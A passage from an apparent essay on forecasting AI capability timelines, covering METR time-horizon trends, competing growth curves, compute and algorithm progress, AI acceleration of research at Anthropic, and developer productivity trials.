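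The starting level matters less. In a March note on its older tasks, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. If Astra's horizon needs the same correction, a 30% cut adds two months to the wait at the faster rate, and a 60% cut adds five.

The doubling time depends on which models a forecaster includes. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Starting from 40-hour tasks, those rates put year-long tasks 25, 34 and 39 months away. The recent rate is the better guide if whatever caused the speed-up will last; otherwise, the long-run average is.

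### Curves with a changing rate

Other curves let the growth rate change. In the table, h is the horizon, y is its base-2 logarithm and t is time. Each example starts from a 40-hour horizon with an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, but the later changes in the rate are invented for illustration.

| Curve | Formula | Example | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y = a + bt | The rate never changes | 20 |
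| Piecewise linear | y = a + bt, with a new b after a certain date | After a year, doublings take seven months | 28 |
| Faster than exponential | y = a + bt + ct² | The growth rate rises each year by half its starting value | 15 |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | The horizon becomes infinite after three years | 13 |
| S-shaped | h = γ × σ(δ₁t + δ₂) | The horizon levels off at 4,000 hours | 24 |

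If the S-shaped curve levelled off at 1,000 hours instead, the horizon would never reach 2,000.

A hyperbola reaches infinity at a definite date, t₀. A forecaster who thinks that human-level AI has no finite horizon needs a curve like this. The formula breaks down at t₀, so it is useful only for dates before then.

The five examples are hard to tell apart at first. After six months they give horizons between 126 and 160 hours, a much smaller spread than the uncertainty in METR's measurements, so a forecaster who waited that long to see which curve was right would probably learn very little.

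### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI tested which curves would have predicted past progress best. It used four measures:

- the ECI, which Epoch extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, which Epoch built from FrontierMath and several easier benchmarks
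- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning code.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, followed by two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and then a line with at most one bend. The other five all curve upwards: a line with a logarithmic term that slowly steepens it, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. Because the time horizons were already expressed as logarithms, the exponential means that the horizon's growth rate itself grows exponentially.

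A flexible curve will usually fit past data better than a simple one, even if it predicts worse. Epoch therefore scored the curves on data not used to fit them, using *expanding-window cross-validation*. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a given date, measured the error in the curve's predictions for later models, then added the next model to the data and repeated. The first window ended in January 2024 for time horizons and in June 2024 for the ECI. The main score was the average error over the following six months.

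Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, since the choice of models can affect the result. One version kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a value, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. Epoch then removed data points, one at a time or in blocks, to see whether a different curve would fit best. The broad conclusions were the same across all four versions and after the removals.

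Progress had accelerated on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across these three measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several of the upward curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

The evidence that progress sped up is strong, but the winning curve is of limited use for forecasting because it describes a change that had already happened. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and nobody fitting curves that June could have drawn the second line. The test also measures accuracy over six months, when the candidate curves are close together, while forecasting when AI could do year-long tasks requires looking 20 to 40 months ahead. That far out, the choice between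 two straight lines and a hyperbola could determine the forecast date, and the study doesn't settle which to use.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. This may be because the test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

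The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. They also overlap, because the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much, because developers have worked hard on programming and mathematics, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning since a computer can check the answers.

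Progress may have sped up again since the period Epoch studied. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

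Public scores suggest a smaller speedup for the field as a whole. The highest ECI score rose from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 174 in November 2026. That is 19 points a year, about 1.3 times the earlier rate of 15. Epoch's new method may account for some of the increase. Anthropic had been behind its rivals on the index, so part of its faster progress could be catching up.

### The case for an S-curve

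Many technologies improve exponentially at first and then level off, following an S-shaped curve. The curve's turning point, or *inflection*, comes at half the final level, after which each month adds less than the one before. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit such a curve at least as well as an exponential one.

One analysis used METR's original time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A single S-curve fitted to these data had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, before the analysis was written. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

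Their second model offers a reason for the shape. It treats a model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Basic ability and reasoning each follow an S-curve, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted curves put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. On this account, progress looked exponential because reasoning began improving quickly just as the gains from larger models and more data were running out. Without another breakthrough of similar size, the horizon would level off.

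Ge and colleagues also prove that such a product can grow for a long time. In the simplest case, where the S-curves are identical and their inflections are evenly spaced, the product's growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of curves that have not yet levelled off. It therefore falls as each curve levels off, and eventually reaches zero. On a logarithmic chart, the line should become less steep after the first inflection, but METR's line has become steeper. The fitted model can accommodate this steepening because its reasoning curve starts late and can rise faster, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

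The comparison of errors is weaker evidence than it appears. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted and scored the single S-curve on the horizons themselves, so a 10% error counts far more for the newest models. Missing GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes by 10% adds 190 to the squared error, while predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4 adds only 29. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues scored every curve on the data they had used to fit it. They accept that the comparison isn't fair. They say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they still consider continued exponential growth plausible.

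METR rejects S-curves for a different reason. It has seen no slowdown, and the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the final level. The mathematics supports this, because an S-curve falls below the exponential it resembles by the share of the final level it has reached. At 1% of that level it is 1% lower, at 10% it is 10% lower, and it is not 50% lower until the inflection point. A twofold error in the measured horizon would hide even the 50% gap.

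But if the early data can't reveal a ceiling, METR can't use them to rule one out either. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but its comparison covered only models released up to March 2025, before much of the recent speed-up.

Later measurements count against both of the specific curves. If the inflection came in June 2025, it fell between the releases of o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5, with 138. The horizon should then level off at about twice its value at the inflection, or between 188 and 276 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same tasks in December 2025, slightly above that range, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two months later. Even the low end of Opus 4.6's estimated range, 5.3 hours, is above the predicted ceiling, though METR measured it on the revised tasks.

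The two-part model is harder to test because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. METR could barely measure the best models then, since only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The first useful evidence is Astra's horizon of about 40 hours in September. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the long-run exponential trend had implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Astra was therefore well above that trend, while the two-part model had projected that progress would fall below it.

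Most of the human times for METR's newest tasks are estimates. These estimates would have to be at least twice the true times for Astra to be on the exponential trend instead of above it, and the error would have to be even larger for growth to have plateaued. The predicted levelling-off has therefore probably not begun. The broader claim, that growth will stop without new breakthroughs, is still open and is difficult to refute, since anyone can explain continued growth by adding another S-curve with a later inflection.

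### Objections to extrapolation

Even a curve that fits the data perfectly doesn't explain what caused the growth. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months for ten years, a model could complete tasks that would take one person more than 200 million years. Long before that, the trend would end or the measure would become meaningless, and the curve doesn't show when. It can therefore support a forecast only if there is some reason to think that the sources of past growth will continue. Ge and colleagues read METR's forecast as a bet that new breakthroughs will keep arriving. The main factors that could sustain or change the trend are computing power, better algorithms and AI's own help with research.

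There is some support for extrapolation, however. The horizon doubled nearly nine times in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to Astra, and it kept growing when developers shifted from larger models to reasoning. A forecast of year-long tasks requires fewer than six more doublings. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that the method estimates horizons without using release dates, so it doesn't force them to line up over time. A forecaster who expects a slowdown also has to make assumptions about when and why it will happen.

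Progress can also be faster than a trend predicts. *Think Fast* extrapolated from AI models from 2019 to April 2026 and forecast that the time horizon for answers given without written reasoning would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the model was close to saturating the tasks. Progress that was forecast to take about four years apparently took months.

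Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that test scores can rank models but cannot show whether AI is improving exponentially or has stalled, because a small rise in a score may reflect a huge gain in ability or hardly any. For scientific breakthroughs, Lewis argues, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and raising it further would matter much less.

This objection does little to undermine a forecast date, because a curve crosses a threshold on the same day whether the chart shows hours or their logarithm. The scale matters when a forecaster picks a straight line because it looks simplest, since the same line would be curved on another scale. Past data can help with that choice, as Epoch's test did, but only for the range they cover.

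A more serious problem is that the formula needs a starting horizon above zero, and AI has none on tasks it cannot yet do. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. A score of zero has no doubling time, so it doesn't show whether the ability is six months or 20 years away.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation predicts the rate of progress fairly well on tasks AI can already do to some extent, but badly on other tasks. He cites the researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, the abilities that stood out by 2025. He also cites an influential 2013 economics paper, which assumed that computers could only do tasks for which a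 programmer could write the rules. Deep learning removed that limit within a decade. Erdil thinks people who extrapolate usually expect too little, because they imagine a better version of the AI they already have.

For tasks that AI cannot do, Erdil proposes reasoning from the human brain, because its resources are known to be enough for them. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over 30 years of learning. Developers already have that much computing power but lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution took at most 10⁴⁵ operations to produce one, and Erdil estimates that AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ by 2025.

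He then assumes that the computing power needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 to 19 factors of ten in between. If developers cover three of them by 2030, their chance of success is about 20%, which he halves to allow for errors in the model. He considers the resulting 10% too low, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

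Erdil's criticism of extrapolation is stronger than his alternative, which avoids anchoring on present abilities but replaces a measured trend with a guess about an enormous range. If the upper end were 10³⁵ instead of 10⁴⁵, the same calculation would give 33–60% before the halving. Forecasts based on biology had the same weakness in 2020.

Even for tasks AI can do, a trend measured on one set of tasks may not hold for another. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from the ECI with what OpenAI and Google report about the same models' work inside the companies. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work followed the same trend from a lower starting point, a 33-fold gap would delay every forecast date by five doublings, or 18 months at the latest rate. But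 Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, which would lengthen the delay.

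## Computing power, algorithms and AI's help with AI research

A forecaster can estimate how fast computing power, algorithms and AI's help with research will each improve, and work out the capability trend from those estimates instead of extending a curve. Forecasters who do this can anticipate a change of pace before it shows up in any curve, but they need more assumptions, and outsiders can't check several of the most important ones.

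### Effective compute and its limits

If training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute, the product of the two, grows twelvefold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude. The AI Futures Project assumes that each order of magnitude adds the same number of ECI points. At 15 points a year, each order of magnitude adds about 14 points.

If training compute stopped growing, algorithms alone would add less than seven points a year. Even that is optimistic, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

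80,000 Hours estimates that training compute is growing more than fourfold a year, while Kwa (2026), in a note on research at Anthropic, estimates that compute is tripling. Growth at either rate soon becomes expensive. Suppose that a training run costs $500 million and draws 100 megawatts, and that chips do 1.4 times as much computation per dollar and per watt each year. With fourfold growth, a run three years later would cost about $12 billion and draw 2.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so a shortage of either could slow growth even if a company has plenty of money. Money has not run short so far because, as Todd shows, the leading companies' revenue has been growing faster than compute.

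It is harder to judge whether a shortage of data will slow progress. With reinforcement learning, a model can generate its own training data wherever a program can check the answers, but this helps much less with work that can't be scored automatically. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has no separate limit on data. Eli Lifland, who helped build it, guesses that adding one would make the predicted dates a little later.

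Developers can also run out of computing power to reallocate. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its training compute to 50% increases it 50-fold without buying any chips, but after that it can at most double the share. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January figures, attributes the recent growth of about tenfold a year to this shift. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of spending. 80,000 Hours estimates that this point has passed, but the time horizons reported in November show no slowdown. Either developers could reallocate more than the essay assumed, or something else is now sustaining the pace.

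### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as *biological anchors*, used the same inputs. Cotra made several estimates of the compute needed to train such AI with 2020 algorithms and gave each a weight. They ranged from the computation in one human lifetime of learning to the computation in the whole of evolution, with several estimates based on neural networks in between. The forecast assumed that the requirement would fall each year as algorithms improved, and that developers could afford more compute as prices fell and budgets grew. The probability of such AI by a given year was the total weight on the requirements that a developer could afford by then. The median date, when this probability reached 50%, was about 2050, which Cotra later revised to about 2040.

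Cotra's estimates of prices and budgets were close, but Cotra greatly underestimated progress in algorithms, expecting them to improve by about 30% a year, mainly on the evidence of one image-recognition task. The actual rate was closer to 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%. That 65-fold difference equals nearly four years of growth in compute at Kwa's rate. Critics focused mostly on the biological inputs, but much of the forecast's error came from applying a measurement of one task to AI in general.

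### Faster researchers and faster research

Since 2020, forecasters have had to account for a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI. Its effect depends on the difference between *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or a team's work, and *research acceleration*, the factor by which AI progress as a whole speeds up. For example, a researcher who writes code five times faster doesn't produce better models five times faster.

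Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the simplest account of why. If a share p of the work runs k times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole runs faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

If half the work runs five times faster, the whole job runs 1 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.67 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the whole job would run only twice as fast.

The law assumes that people go on doing the same mix of work. But when code becomes cheap, researchers can write more of it and try ideas they would have skipped. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half their time and the mix had stayed fixed, neither code nor research could have more than doubled. Kwa therefore uses a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas) that lets the mix change:

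researcher uplift = M^β

where M is the growth in code and β is the share of time that coding used to take. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is 2.83.

This result hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers would shift their time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in code implies that AI makes coding about 23 times faster, and uplift is 2.75. If it substitutes well, researchers would code almost all day, so a 4.2-fold speed-up would be enough to produce the same rise, and uplift is 3.07.

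The weaker assumption is that the new code is as valuable as the old. AI may write more lines to do the same thing, and people may build tools they would not have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a program that diagrams a project's dependencies. If AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same task, a rough figure from a METR experiment, and AI helps most with the least important code, uplift falls to about 1.8–2.1. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though others at METR disagree with Kwa's note.

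Newer figures make the calculation less useful. Anthropic reported in its October securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Kwa's estimate is least sensitive to the choice of formula at around an eightfold rise. With a 45-fold rise, the same equations give an uplift of between 3.7 and 12, before any correction for wordy or barely useful code.

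Kwa then converts uplift into research acceleration using Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays fixed, an uplift of 2.83 speeds research up by a factor of 1.77, and doubling research speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. The exponents are guesses, but some correction of this kind is necessary because AI that codes faster doesn't give a company more chips for experiments.

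### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model treats these relationships as a feedback loop. Its inputs include the number of human researchers, the compute available for experiments and training, AI's coding ability, and AI's *research taste*, or judgement about which experiments to run and what the results mean. Together they determine how fast algorithms improve. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, which makes the next AI more capable, and that AI then contributes more to research. In August the forecasters added the time a company needs to train a new AI before it benefits from better algorithms, which made very fast growth less likely.

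The simulation first reaches the Automated Coder and then, as research taste improves, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Taste matters because an AI that could do all the coding but chose experiments badly would waste much of a company's computing power. In Lifland's settings, the best researchers' taste is worth about four times that of a median researcher.

The effective compute that an Automated Coder requires is the hardest input to set. The forecasters estimate it in three ways and combine the results.

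- The *time-horizon* anchor extends METR's trend to a chosen length of task.
- The *uplift* anchor extends the growth in how much AI speeds up coding, as in Kokotajlo's calculation earlier.
- The *revenue* anchor uses the leading AI company's sales, which have so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If the company would be earning 100 times as much when the Automated Coder arrived, the milestone would be 30 points away.

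The forecasters give the uplift anchor the most weight. Revenue measures capability less directly, because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

Forecasters also adjust the results using their own judgement. In August, Brendan Halstead used the model to estimate a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, then lowered it to 60% to allow for anything the model left out.

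### METR's assessment of Anthropic

There was little direct evidence for the loop until METR studied one company from the inside. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. It had benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to test them itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

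METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), the score rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since then. The size of the speed-up depends on the analysis.

| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 times |
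| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Much of the wider range comes from different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The data are therefore much stronger evidence for some speed-up than for a speed-up by a factor of 1.9.

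METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its later rise is not real progress. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's pace. Anthropic's fairly slow period before late 2025 could also make its later growth look faster.

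The unreleased models are evidence for a lasting change in the rate of progress. Data from public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. According to Mowshowitz, adding the unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. One researcher told METR that ideas used to take a day or two to implement, so people skipped many that they now try. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the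 most important parts of training.

Readers cannot check the 80% figure because, METR reports, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A published chart shows the change in the benchmark slope, but AI's share of the credit for it rests on METR's judgement. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

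### From METR's estimate to 2027

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI's contribution alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. A simple calculation gives the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, its contribution alone raises the speed to 1 + 0.72 = 1.72 times the old rate. Changing either the 1.9 or the 80% changes the result considerably.

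| Total speed-up | If AI caused 50% of the extra speed | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 times | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 2.9 times | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Even the group's most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Greenblatt had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold acceleration this year. In *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, progress reaches 1.7 times its old rate in about April 2027, so by METR's estimates, actual progress is five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

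An acceleration of this size implies that AI helps the researchers themselves much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works through the steps for a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Training compute grows no faster than before, so algorithms must supply all the extra speed. If they used to provide between half and two-thirds of progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2–3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.
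2. Algorithms come from both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour still. Cotra's rough answer is 10 times.

Greenblatt's formula, by contrast, needs an uplift of only 3.5 for the same doubling. With estimates this far apart, it is hard to infer from a measured acceleration how productive researchers have become. Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12, close to the estimate of 10, but this is weak support because the figure comes from informal polls in which employees answered with emoji. If it were accurate, Greenblatt's formula would imply that research is running almost four times as fast as before, about twice what METR found.

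Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the SAR.

| Method | Forecast for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether the inputs are treated as uncertain |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on uplift | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year ago |
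| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027, if better software can sustain the feedback without more chips |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from the few simulations that matched METR's estimate, in a model in which such an acceleration was very unlikely. The date moved later when the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026. They are still unsure why the model was wrong, so its least likely simulations may match the present for the wrong reasons.

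The straight-line forecast of research taste is more persuasive because it assumes no further speed-up and doesn't depend on how much of the recent speed-up AI caused. But its result varies with how good AI's research taste already is. In the median simulation behind the February date, AI matched the research taste of a median human researcher by September. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks whose answers researchers could verify.

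Like the group's August methods, these are not independent of one another, and several use the same data from Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that progress is accelerating but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Even so, Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### The companies' own measures

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extrapolated from the company's data and projected that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

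Such dates depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 90% in about December 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches it in about February 2027. Even the later date could be too early, since the last tenth of the work may be much harder to automate than the first.

In November, OpenAI reported how often agents finish research tasks without help. Of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46% in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users. By Amdahl's law, the weak areas will increasingly limit the overall speed-up as the strong ones take less time. Success rates also don't show how much time people spend finding and fixing the failures, which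 could cancel some of the gain.

Anthropic has also directly estimated how much AI speeds up its research. In April it said the effect was "well short" of a sustained doubling of progress. In August it said publicly that the speedup was significant but not yet twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version of the August document had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

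The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. The company crosses it when progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic's securities filing said the company "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The measurements are too uncertain to show exactly when a company passes a factor of 2.

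### Bottlenecks, self-reports and checkable tasks

Sceptics of a 2027 date can grant that AI has sped up research and still doubt that the speed-up will continue. AI doesn't shorten a training run that takes weeks, and every extra experiment competes for the same chips. Linch (2026) observes in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that doubling physicists' thinking speed would not have halved the time it took to build the atomic bomb. Linch takes this as evidence that the uplift AI gives researchers must already be large. By the same reasoning, further uplift may bring smaller and smaller gains.

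If compute for experiments is a strict bottleneck, it sets a ceiling on the pace of progress that no amount of AI labour can raise. If labour can partly replace compute, for example because better researchers choose more informative experiments, progress can keep accelerating, though by less than the growth in labour. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a ceiling close to today's pace, but Anthropic redacted the details, and a company may not be able to see a bottleneck until it reaches it.

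Whether AI's help with AI research keeps speeding up progress depends on how quickly returns to research diminish. For example, say that doubling the efficiency of algorithms takes six months, and that each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. If the better AI doubles the rate of research each time, the next doubling takes 4.5 months and the one after that 3.4. The intervals shrink so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. If the better AI raises the rate of research only 1.2 times, the next doubling takes 7.5 months and the one after that 9.4, so progress slows down even though AI keeps getting better at research. A measured acceleration of 1.7 is compatible with either case. Forecasters need to know how the acceleration changes from one generation of models to the next, and they have only about a year of data.

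Self-reports are a poor way to fill the gap. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on experienced developers' tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (METR, 2026), but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR thinks developers probably work faster with AI now, but the selection problem described earlier makes its later trial weak evidence of how much faster. Lower pay may have added to that problem, and METR could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

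People may also honestly report the wrong quantity. METR (2026), in a survey of people who use AI at work, separates gains in speed from gains in value. Someone who uses AI to finish a task ten times faster has gained little if the task was hardly worth doing. METR (2026) also thought the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample and the way the company had framed the questions. Constant exaggeration would not distort a trend much, but people may exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive.

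Most of the firmer evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and is unsure how far it applies to wider abilities, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The same limit applied to the earlier acceleration that Epoch AI found. If AI is speeding up progress only on checkable tasks, the index could keep rising at 29 points a year while AI's judgement about what to study, which a SAR needs, improved much more slowly. But much AI research consists of checkable work, such as making a training run more efficient, so progress on well-specified tasks could strengthen the feedback loop considerably before poor judgement limited it.

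The AI Futures Project's dates all assume no deliberate slowdown. The forecasters are not predicting this, and they argue for a pause or a much slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called on the industry to slow down. If a SAR had a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there were a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance would be 42%. A forecaster could then think a SAR likely in 2027 if there is no slowdown, but less likely than not overall.

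## From test scores to real work

Most of the trends described so far are in test scores, which can overstate how much paid work a model could do. Benchmarks consist mostly of self-contained tasks whose answers a program can check, and the program may pass work that a client would send back. Real jobs also depend on knowing an organisation and dealing with other people, which few benchmarks test. A model with a high average score can still fail occasionally in ways that would ruin a long project.

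### METR's trials with software developers

In early 2025 the best models could resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. Yet in METR's (2025) trial from the same period, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI while believing it had made them faster. The trial covered 16 developers working on 246 tasks in their own projects, and the confidence interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%.

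The two results are compatible, because the benchmark measures AI working alone and the trial measured a person working with AI. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to fix a bug by hand, and an AI has a 50% chance of fixing it. If explaining the bug and checking the AI's work takes 15 minutes, using the AI takes 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes on average. If explaining and checking takes 35 minutes, the average is 65, and the AI slows the developer down. AI saves time only if its chance of success is greater than the time spent explaining and checking divided by the time the task takes by hand. People who know a project well fix its bugs quickly, so AI has to be more reliable before it helps them.

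METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that presented the first result as proof of an 18% productivity boost, which METR did not claim.

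These estimates probably understate the savings because of the selection problem described earlier. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Leaving out even a few such tasks could change the estimate a lot. If AI saves 4% of the time on each of nine two-hour tasks and cuts a tenth task from 20 hours to two, the total saving is 49%, compared with 4% when the tenth task is left out.

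*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, supports this explanation. It estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers' predictions were therefore informative, even though their impressions in the first trial had been wrong.

### Code that passes the tests

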